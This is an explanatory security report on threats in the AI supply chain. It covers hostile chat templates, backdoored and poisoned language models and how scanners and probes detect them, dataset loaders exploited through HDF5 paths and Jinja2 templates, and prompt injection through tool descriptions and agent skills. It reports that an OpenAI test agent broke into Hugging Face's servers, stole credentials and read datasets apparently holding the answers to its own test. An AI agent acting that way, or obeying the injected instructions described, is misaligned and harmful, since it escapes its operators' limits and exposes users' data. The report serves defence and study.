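On AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on agents, the altered template made two models carry out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of cases. A third, Qwen3-8B, did so in only 19%, mostly because it kept to the user's task or reached its output limit while reasoning, so its lower rate isn't evidence that it resists the attack. Existing defences against hostile instructions mostly failed because they filter or mark off text from emails, web pages and tools, whereas the template writes into the system message. On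 a different benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate against another model from 83% to 36%, but the model then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, and its scanners did not flag them. In June 2025, Pillar Security (2025), where some of these researchers work, had reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models locally. The company says the platforms did not classify it as a vulnerability of theirs and left users to vet their own models.

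### Five malicious models in November 2026

Until late 2026, the published demonstrations came from researchers. On 26 November, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup. Malspark's report, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), describes five malicious models from two accounts, with a total of 2,428 downloads by 27 November.

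| Account and model | Downloads | Hidden in the file | What the template added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k, a 9B "abliterated" Qwen3.5 | 1,488 | A Windows program | An order to begin every answer with a command |
| Mir2k, "Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored" | 458 | The same program, compressed | The same order |
| timdedid, three identical Qwen3 1.7B models | 482 in total | Nothing | An order to AI agents to download and run a script |

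Loading these files did no harm. A GGUF file's header lists where each tensor begins and ends, and loaders such as llama.cpp read only those ranges. The Mir2k account had appended its program after the last tensor, so the loaders never ran it. The templates could not start it either, because these loaders render templates in a restricted engine with no access to Python.

The Mir2k template instructed the model to open each answer with one line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. The attack worked only if the user copied and ran that line. The command then found the model file on disk, extracted the program from the end of that file and started it. The program stole saved browser passwords, targeted cryptocurrency wallets, recorded keystrokes and mined cryptocurrency when the machine was idle.

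The attack in the timdedid models' chat template could work without the user's help. When the latest message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system directive telling an agent with a PowerShell tool to download a script and run it in a hidden window. This could succeed only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark could not recover the script, so nobody has established what it did.

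Only the timdedid models fit the definition of a backdoor given earlier, and their trigger is so common that a tester who looked at the prompt would have encountered it within minutes. The Mir2k template affected every answer and relied on timing to avoid detection. The account uploaded its two models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced both templates twice on 26 November. The first replacement looked for the model in a fixed download folder, and the second searched the user's whole profile. ThreatRoundup adds that the account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected soon.

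A team that reviewed only the template on 25 November would have approved it. If the team had also pinned that version, it would have kept the hidden program but never received the instruction that led users to run it. A team whose servers fetched the newest version would have received both the program and the instruction.

The word "victims" in Malspark's headline is too strong. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that Malspark says in its own report that downloads are not people, and that nobody knows how many machines the program infected. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November had the program without the trigger. The download counters kept rising after the report, reaching 2,807 by 28 November (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*).

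Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but on 29 November Cornelißen found a copy of a timdedid model still available from Ollama, another service that distributes models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. Its hash matched that of the malicious file. Once a team knows a file is malicious, it can use the hash to search for every copy, including renamed ones on its own servers.

Antivirus engines and pickle scanners had raised no alert on the files. Cornelißen points out one reason, which is that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. Düzgün adds that half a megabyte of filler followed the uncompressed program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. Düzgün also notes that compression removed every recognisable signature from the other copy. A simpler check, which needs no signatures, is to calculate from the header where the last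 tensor ends and compare that with the length of the file. The safetensors loader already does this and rejects any file with bytes left over.

### Reading every template

Other large scans suggest that malicious templates are rare. In January 2026, *Trust at Inference Time* by Hodgkinson examined about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face, downloading only the first 20 MB or so of each file to get the template. After removing duplicates and grouping similar entries, Hodgkinson had roughly 50 distinct templates worth inspecting and found none that were malicious. *Canary*, another audit of GGUF models on the hub, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 models, with no false positives. The totals aren't directly comparable, because Malspark counted models that were online on one particular day and each project used its own criteria to distinguish odd templates from malicious ones. The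 absence of false positives also doesn't show how many malicious templates a tool missed.

Hodgkinson looked especially for models whose repository page showed one template while the file contained another, a trick Pillar Security had warned about. The mismatches in that collection came from differences of style or from publishers targeting different programs. A mismatch therefore had zero precision there as a signal of malice, though it was still a sensible way to choose what to read.

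Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing a downloaded template with the one the original lab published. This catches any added lines, but it also flags every template that a company has adapted for its own purposes. They also suggest searching for templates that combine a loop over the messages, a test for a particular phrase in the user's text and an instruction inserted if the test succeeds. That rule would have caught the poisoned files in their study, but an attacker who expects it can encode the phrase or split the logic into separate blocks to avoid detection.

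There are few enough distinct templates to review them all, which offers a way round both problems. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 across about 180,000 GGUF repositories in April 2026. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 520 hours, and a language model could do a first pass much faster. Pillar Security had counted around 2,600 in January, so about six new ones appeared each day. Any change to the text makes a new template, so an attacker can't hide a malicious one among identical copies of a good one. Attackers could respond by uploading thousands of harmless variants, but that would be conspicuous.

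An individual team has an easier option, which is to ignore the template in the file and supply one it has reviewed. In llama.cpp, this takes a single setting.

### Looking for backdoors in weights

Nobody can read weights the way they can read a template, so the obvious alternative is to test what the model does. This is difficult because there are so many possible triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 125 trillion three-word phrases, which would take about four years to test at a million per second. The tester also has to recognise the bad output, which may look like an ordinary mistake.

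Testing under the wrong conditions can miss even a common trigger. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes a model whose weights carry a backdoor that acts when the model has evidence that tools are available, whatever the wording of the prompt. Tested as a plain chatbot, the model is helpful and harmless. The backdoor acts only in the first turn of a conversation, so follow-up questions also get clean answers. The shop could catch this backdoor by testing the assistant with the same quantized file, adapter, template and tools it will use in production. The test would run on an isolated machine with fake credentials and a log of network requests. It would probably miss a backdoor triggered by an unusual phrase.

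The largest public effort to find backdoors by examining finished models was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's weights without giving the model any input. It is fast and works best on small models when clean reference models are available, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that switches the model's behaviour. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew.

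Detectors built for one domain, such as images, often failed in another. The report's findings are most pessimistic for large language models. It calls traditional detection methods for these models "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because of the number of possible texts and because triggers can be abstract ideas or conversational context.

TrojAI also found that models can acquire triggers by accident. A classifier trained on images in which cows mostly stand on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut just like a planted one. This makes false positives harder to define, because a detector that finds such a trigger has found a real weakness but no evidence that the publisher did anything wrong. The shop would have good reason to reject the model, but not to report the publisher.

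*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that narrows the search for backdoor triggers in language models. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their training, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text and collects strings that recur in it. It then ranks these strings by how they change the model's output probabilities and attention. The method needs no retraining and no advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful output.

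*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the evaluation covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In the harder task, where the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models. This is a considerable advance on TrojAI's verdict, at least for backdoors that respond to a fixed string. There is no single string to recover when the trigger is a condition such as "tools are available".

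Microsoft's team told The Hacker News that the scanner has a low false positive rate. Even a 1% rate would produce about 32,000 false alarms across the whole hub, and small tests can't show that the rate is lower than that. A scanner that raised no false alarms on 30 clean models could still have a false positive rate of nearly 10%. But a team choosing between three candidate models could tolerate even that rate, because it could check each alarm by trying the reconstructed trigger.

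A scanner may not need to recover the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also set off backdoors, and that their position in the prompt made little difference. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model that repeats a hateful sentence when the prompt begins with a deployment marker. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor. How well similar phrases work as triggers therefore seems to depend on the backdoor. Finding such phrases would still help an analyst decide where to look, but it doesn't confirm that the finding is real.

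### Watching activations while the model runs

A model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, provide another kind of evidence. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers as a warning score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes probes built by MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2024 that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The researchers fitted the probes using examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

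*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports the result as an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, not a false-positive rate. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of exactly 99% would catch only about 58% of triggered inputs at a threshold that allowed one false alarm per thousand ordinary inputs. The paper also cautions that the signal may disappear in another model family, or if an attacker trains the backdoor to evade a known probe.

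Probes can raise an alarm when a trigger arrives, so they are useful for monitoring the shop's assistant in service. Unlike trigger reconstruction, they don't help the shop check before deployment whether a model that has seen no trigger contains a backdoor.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied the internal mechanism of a backdoor in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it. Because the researchers already knew the trigger, the work is more useful for investigating a confirmed backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

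Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can reduce the threat but can't be sure that a model is clean after they try to remove the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites somewhat more hopeful evidence that a specialised form of adversarial training improved removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. For most teams, replacing a suspect model is cheaper than repairing it.

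### What the undetectability theorem proves

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, proves that some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable, meaning that no efficient procedure can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

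The more general result covers a tester who can only send inputs and see outputs. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone can verify the signature. The attacker can add a routine to any classifier that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The routine changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid and otherwise passes on the original answer. To find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, the tester would have to produce a valid signature without the key, which is infeasible if the scheme is secure.

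The stronger result holds even when the tester has full access, including to the weights and training data. It applies to methods that compute random functions of the input, then learn from the results. The attacker uses the prescribed training algorithm and data but tampers with the randomness. Under the cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the tampered choices from truly random ones.

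Neither result makes scanners for open language models pointless. The signature construction adds a routine to the model, and its proof covers only testers who query the model, so someone who can inspect the file might notice the routine. The stronger proof applies to particular learning methods that differ a good deal from how developers train language models. Both results also describe what a skilled attacker could do. The title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) states that backdoors made by poisoning training data lack this kind of protection. Evidence from Microsoft's scanner supports this, since models that memorise their poisoned examples can leak the trigger.

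The theorem still allows defences that don't depend on detection. A user with a trusted copy of the original can compare the files, and in 2025 Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan published work on removing backdoors without detecting them first. But the theorem does mean that a scanner's developer can't use a detection rate measured on known kinds of backdoor, even a sound one, to certify that a model contains no backdoor.

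## Datasets that attack the loader or the trained model

An untrusted dataset can compromise the machine that loads it, or put a backdoor into a clean model that is fine-tuned on it. A dataset that attacks the loader has to contain something for the loader to act on, such as a path or a template, and an analyst who knows where to look can find it. A poisoned example, however, may be ordinary text that has no effect until someone trains a model on it.

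### How a dataset can attack its reader

A dataset on a hub usually has a configuration that tells the loader which files to open and how to divide them into training and test data. Some datasets also come with a Python loading script, which older versions of Hugging Face's `datasets` library ran by default. Later versions required the user to set `trust_remote_code`, the same option as for models, and version 4.0 dropped support for the scripts. techscoop's *Hugging Face AI-Agent Breach* points out that file extensions such as .json and .csv are a poor guide to the risk, because the program that processes the files may run code even when the files contain none.

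Hubs are especially exposed because their own servers open uploaded datasets, for example to show a preview, so an attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to download one. In July 2026, an intruder got into Hugging Face this way. OpenAI was responsible for the intruder, an AI agent it was running in an internal test of its models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, traced the entry to a malicious dataset, and the company's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a detailed timeline.

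There were two ways in, and both went through a loader that followed the instructions in a dataset's configuration. The first used HDF5, a format for large arrays of numbers that is common in science. An HDF5 file can describe an array and give the path of another file that holds the raw data, a feature called external storage. The agent uploaded valid HDF5 files with paths to files on Hugging Face's server. Heber (2026), in *When an HDF5 file points outside itself*, describes what followed:

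1. The server opened the uploaded file to process it.
2. The HDF5 library followed the path and read the local file.
3. The server returned the contents through its programming interface, as it would with any other data.

One file the agent read this way was `/proc/self/environ`, where Linux lists a running program's settings, often including passwords and access keys. The agent also obtained the source code of the program that was reading its files.

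According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face's loader used an approved list to restrict which web addresses a dataset could fetch data from, but didn't check paths on the server itself. The mistake resembles the one in Diffusers, where the check for custom code and the step that loaded the code looked at different files.

The second way in let the agent run code. noze reports that the agent put a template written in Jinja2, the language that chat templates normally use, in a reference specification for fsspec, a Python library that opens files wherever they are stored. The specification lists the locations of a dataset's pieces, and templates save its author from writing out the same long address thousands of times. Hugging Face's loader let templates reach Python's own functions, so the agent could write one that executed any Python code.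 The old copies of llama-cpp-python had the same kind of flaw. A developer can avoid it by rendering templates in a sandbox, or by replacing them with plain text substitution, which is enough to fill in an address.

Hugging Face's first disclosure described both routes as code execution, but the later timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes, says that the HDF5 route only read files. A scanner that searches datasets for code would therefore have found nothing wrong with the HDF5 files. To detect the attack, it would have had to list the files' external references without following them.

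### Was HDF5 at fault?

The HDF Group, which maintains the format, says that HDF5 had no vulnerability. External storage has been part of the format since version 1.0.0 and behaved as documented. *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, published by the group, calls the attack a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority gets a program to use its authority on their behalf. The HDF5 library has no permissions of its own and can read any file that the calling program can. Hugging Face's server had access to secrets and accepted files from strangers, so it was up to the server to refuse the path.

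This is a fair account of the cause, but a developer who only wants to read a table of numbers could easily not know that the file can point to data outside itself. Heber concedes that "'Working as designed' does not resolve the issue". The HDF Group wants to add a mode for untrusted files that denies access to outside resources by default. Until then, upgrading HDF5 won't protect anyone, because Hugging Face fixed the problem in its own software. Other services that open strangers' HDF5 files have to make the same fix themselves. The HDF Group advises them to reject external storage unless they need it, to limit which files the reader can open, and to treat external links, virtual datasets and plugins with the same caution. Older Keras models also use HDF5, so a team should check those files too.

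### What the intruder reached

The agent spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to timeline excerpts in skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. It collected credentials from the server that processed datasets and moved into other systems. One stolen credential gave it administrator rights over several clusters of machines because somebody had set up the account with far too many privileges, according to noze.

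The only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets, which apparently held solutions to the kind of test it was taking. It also read records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face, whose AI-assisted monitoring had raised the alarm, found no effect on other public models, datasets, hosted applications or packages. The agent gained permission to change source code, but noze reports that a review found no unauthorised changes and that the published packages matched their expected hashes.

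Most of this comes from the victim's own investigation. noze noted that no independent forensic team had confirmed it, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that finding no bulk extraction in the logs doesn't prove that no data was taken. The claim about packages is easier to trust than the claim about stolen data, because anyone who kept an older copy of a package can compare it with the current one.

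Hugging Face closed both routes, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. According to Forkast, it also cut its workers off from the cloud service that issues credentials. A network rule couldn't have stopped the server from reading its own files, but it could have kept the agent from getting so far beyond that server. Forkast's conclusion that network controls don't help against a flaw in local processing is therefore true only of the first step, when the server read its own files.

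The same HDF5 file would probably do less damage to the shop with the support assistant, because the shop's training job doesn't publish what it reads. A stolen password would end up in the training data, and the attacker would get it only if the shop shared that data or the finished model repeated it. A template that runs code would be as dangerous to the shop as it was to Hugging Face. The shop can handle both threats the same way as old pickle files, by converting the dataset once on an isolated machine and training only on a plain copy in a format such as Parquet or JSON.

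### Poisoning the public web

A conversion like this keeps every example unchanged, including any that an attacker wrote. To poison a model, an attacker needs to get examples into its training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, a 2023 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes two cheap ways to do this.

The first attack works because many large image datasets are lists of web links. Anyone who downloads the images gets whatever is at those links at the time, which may differ from what the compilers saw. An attacker can buy expired domains and put up different images. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images.

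The second way is to edit Wikipedia just before it takes a snapshot. Dataset builders usually work from these snapshots, which follow a predictable schedule. Volunteers soon undo most vandalism, but an edit captured in a snapshot stays in that copy for good. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that this would amount to about 0.27% of DOLMA, a typical dataset for pretraining (the first and longest stage of a language model's training).

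Whether 0.27% is a lot depends on how much poisoned data an attack requires. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, for example 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The other half, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions.

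Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant that the text was visibly degraded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could reach a share about 1,700 times larger through Wikipedia.

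Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. A rare trigger probably also helps the attacker, because it hardly ever appears in clean text, so adding more clean text wouldn't train the model to ignore it.

Two more experiments used different payloads. In one, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger and refuse those without one. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In the fine-tuning experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. That experiment is the closest to the shop's situation, since fine-tuning datasets are small and often come from one publisher.

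The pretraining result has important limits. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, about the simplest payload possible, because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. When they continued to train Pythia on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. More complicated behaviour, such as an agent that misuses a tool in a particular situation, might take more poisoned examples. The largest model they tested was also small by current standards.

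A fixed number also doesn't work for every kind of training. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of preference data (people's choices between two answers) in which poisoning less than about 5% did not produce a backdoor that worked on all requests. A threshold of 250 poisoned documents therefore doesn't reliably separate safe datasets from dangerous ones. Some attacks will need many more examples, but somebody who can place 250 documents on the web can usually place 2,500.

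### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found cases where clean data makes an attack work. In their main experiment, they told a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers in requests that all mentioned a user called Michael. The replies were lists of numbers and contained no German. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these replies, and it still answered in English. They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if they mentioned Michael, and none if they didn't.

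The effect appeared in quite different settings. The table's last two columns show how often the unwanted behaviour occurred when the trigger was present.

| Unwanted behaviour | Trigger | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Poison alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name Michael | 5,000 number lists | 100,000 number lists | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | The name Michael | 600 obsolete bird names | 20,000 current bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
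| Misaligned answers | A system prompt that asks only for a passing grade | 194 examples of gaming a test (970 when alone) | 776 honest answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading other digits as 7 | A white patch in the corner | 500 mislabelled digits | 9,000 correctly labelled digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The German result depends on "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from data that another copy of the same model produced, even though the data doesn't show the trait. Unlike in the other experiments, an attacker would need to know which base model the victim uses, though publishers of fine-tuned models often disclose that.

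Clarke and colleagues explain the effect as a problem of attribution. If every training example combines the number task with the name Michael, the data doesn't establish whether the German habit goes with the task or the name. The model mostly associates the habit with the task, so the habit doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the task without the habit, which makes the name the more likely explanation.

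They express this in a small regression model. Let P be the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones. Let q run from 0, when the clean examples have nothing in common with the poisoned task, to 1, when they match it. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger, with c much larger than a. The share of the trait that then appears when the trigger is present is

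L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%. The 76% is close to the measured 72%, but this isn't evidence for the theory, because the researchers chose the constants to illustrate the shape of the curve. The formula also wrongly implies that poison alone never has much effect. About 50,000 poisoned examples taught Gemma, another open model, the German habit without any clean data.

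The prediction about unrelated data mostly held. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. Replacing half of the lists only weakened the effect. One set of general instructions still raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 9.7%. Longer training doesn't explain the German answers, because a model trained on the poison alone for as many steps as the largest mixture gave none.

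These findings are consistent with the 250-document experiment. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, every training set contained equal numbers of harmful requests refused without the trigger and harmful requests obeyed with it, so the contrast that Clarke and colleagues describe was always present. Both papers undermine the idea that a little bad data is safe if there is enough good data. But Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models with poisoned data they had made themselves, and did not test pretraining. Nobody has reported such an attack outside a laboratory.

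### What triage can inspect

Hashes work well against expired domains. If the people who compile a list of picture links also publish a hash of each picture, downloaders can reject any picture that has changed. This also discards pictures that their owners have merely resized, which is usually an acceptable loss. But hashes don't catch a hostile edit that was already in a Wikipedia snapshot when someone hashed it. A hash can also miss the data that matters. Hashing the list of links doesn't protect the pictures, and hashing an HDF5 file with external storage covers only the path to the external data.

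Comparing a new version of a dataset with the previous one is most useful for small files that rarely change. A new path, template or script is easy to spot in a 20-line configuration file, and software can hold back the update until someone has read it. Comparing the examples themselves is less useful, because 250 poisoned documents could easily go unnoticed among a million new ones. Comparing versions also can't help with the first one a team downloads.

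The reputation of a source is a reasonable way to decide what to examine first, but it can miss attacks. It would have ranked Wikipedia as low risk, and an expired domain keeps its previous owner's reputation. For lists of links, a more specific signal is whether a domain has changed hands since the list was compiled. Fine-tuning data poses a different problem because developers often buy it from contractors. As Souly and colleagues note, an attacker could join the contractor's staff, and the data would then come from a supplier the developer already trusts.

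Outlier detection looks for examples that differ from the rest. It suits the gibberish documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, since several hundred random tokens in a row are easy to spot. Low precision makes many scanners for rare malicious components impractical, but it matters little here because the team can delete everything the filter flags without investigating it. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model saw about 260 million documents, of which roughly one in a million was poisoned. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of good documents would produce 260,000 false alarms, but deleting those documents would remove only a thousandth of the data. The filter can also miss some poisoned documents, because removing 150 of the 250 would leave 100, too few for the attack to work in that experiment.

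High recall is hard to achieve against an attacker who uses ordinary-looking data, such as a list of numbers or the name of a bird. Souly and colleagues also cite a method that teaches a model responses that never appear in its training text. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

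A team can also change the data instead of searching it. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal where examples came from, such as templates and tags, before mixing sources. They haven't tested this as a defence, but when they deleted the names from every example in the German experiment, the effect disappeared in all nine versions they tried. The shop could replace customers' names with a placeholder, which it may want to do for privacy anyway. This won't help if the trigger is part of the question, such as a product name.

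That leaves trial training, in which a team trains a model on the data and tests how it behaves. The trial has to use the same mixture of data as the final training run, because fine-tuning on a new batch alone can miss the poison that Clarke and colleagues studied. In a series of training sets with 30,000 number lists each, the model never answered in German when all the lists were poisoned, but it did so 58.7% of the time for Michael when 30% were poisoned.

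A small trial run can also miss poisoned pretraining data because it uses only a sample of the text. Suppose a developer with 260 billion tokens tests them by training a 600-million-parameter model on a random sample of 12 billion. If the full collection contains 250 poisoned documents, the sample will contain about 12, and the trial model will almost certainly be unaffected. Training the small model on all the text would avoid this, but would take more than 20 times as much compute.

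The shop can afford a full trial because fine-tuning is comparatively cheap. It still has to find the trigger, which is as hard as in any finished model, but the dataset offers some help. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the trigger had to be something that the poisoned examples shared and the clean ones lacked. If the shop doubts one batch of conversations, it can train one model with the batch and one without. It can then list the names, phrases and formats that are much more common in that batch than elsewhere, and put them into otherwise ordinary requests to both models. This test would probably miss a trigger made of several common words, because no single word on the list would set it off.

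## Plugins, tool servers and agent skills

A backdoored model can only write text. The shop's assistant needs plugins, a loose term that covers tool servers and agent skills, to look up an order, issue a refund or send an email. With plugins, an attacker also doesn't need to poison any training data, because a plugin's author writes text that goes straight to the model.

### How an agent uses a tool

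The program that runs the assistant, known as the host, connects the model to a tool server in five steps:

1. When a session opens, the host asks the server which functions it offers. The server returns a name, a plain-language description and a list of arguments for each one.
2. The host adds these descriptions to the text that the model receives, along with the shop's instructions and the customer's message.
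3. The model chooses a function and writes a request with the arguments filled in.
4. The host sends the request to the server, which runs its own code.
5. The host adds the server's answer to the model's text, and the model continues from there.

The model never receives the server's code, only the description, which arrives in the same stream of text as the shop's own instructions. Suppose a currency converter's description includes an instruction to always pass on the customer's address "for regional rates". A model that follows this will look up the address and send it to the converter, even though the converter's code contains nothing suspicious. The description can also change how the model uses other tools, because the host sends all the descriptions together.

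*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) describes how an agent uses a skill in three stages. At the start of a session, the agent reads the skill's name and short description. If a user's request matches the description, the agent loads the rest of `SKILL.md`, the skill's main file of instructions. It runs the skill's scripts only when those instructions call for them. The scripts run on the user's machine with the user's privileges.

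Defences that mark off untrusted text mostly failed against altered chat templates. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) point out in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* that these defences also fail for skills. A skill consists of instructions, so a hostile line has the same authority as the many legitimate ones around it.

### Four kinds of danger

Some plugins contain hostile code. The security company Koi (2026) found two examples on ClawHub, the marketplace for skills that extend the open-source personal agent OpenClaw. Both skills searched a prediction market, as advertised, but a command around line 180 of a long script gave the attacker control of the machine whenever the user ran a search. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it. Deleting such a skill doesn't always end the attack. Guo and colleagues describe a skill that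 changed the agent's settings so that every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if nobody used it again.

Other plugins carry hostile instructions, with or without hostile code. One skill in the same study began with a "mandatory" policy that forbade the agent from explaining what it was doing and told it only to run the listed commands. Another recast the agent as an "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent" and came with a script that rewrote its stated purpose.

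Even a plugin written in good faith may have a flaw that an attacker can use. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 of 119 CVE records as MCP vulnerabilities. Keyword searches return many unrelated records because the acronym has other meanings. Most of the 24 let an attacker run commands or reach files outside the permitted folder. Flaws in skills are common but rarely get a CVE. Snyk (2026), another security company, found 283 skills on ClawHub, about 7% of the total, whose careless instructions exposed passwords or access keys.

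Finally, a plugin can change after it has been approved. This applies to skills as well as remote servers, because some skills fetch new instructions from the web. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a Snyk technical report (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook's skill told agents to check the site every few hours and download any new version of their instructions. Whoever controlled the site could therefore have redirected the agents of all its users, 1.5 million by the report's count.

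Remote servers also come and go quickly, so an audit of one may be out of date within a week. *Exposed by Design* (2026) searched for public MCP servers in July 2026 and confirmed about 640, of which it audited 414 by interacting with them. Of the 464 servers it confirmed in one search, 193 were missing from the next, three days later.

### Safe apart, unsafe together

Two plugins can be dangerous together even if neither is malicious. To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs three things: private data that the agent can read, outside content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and a way to send data out. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta".

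Suppose the shop's staff have their own copy of the assistant, which customers can't use. It has one tool that looks up orders and another that opens web pages so staff can check suppliers' prices.

| Tools in the session | Private data | Outside content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup only | Yes | No | No |
| Web reader only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

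The web reader can send data out because a web address can contain data, and a site's owner can read every address that visitors request. For example, an attacker could add a sentence to a supplier's page telling AI agents to look up recent orders and then open a page on the attacker's site with the customers' names in the address. If the model follows the instructions, it calls the order tool and then the web reader, both tools work as described, and the names appear in the attacker's server log.

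A scanner that examines one plugin at a time would pass both, because neither is dangerous alone. The shop therefore has to assess all the tools available in a session together. It could restrict the web reader to a fixed list of suppliers' addresses, which keeps data from reaching the attacker unless the attacker can read those suppliers' logs. It could also use the two tools in separate sessions that share no text.

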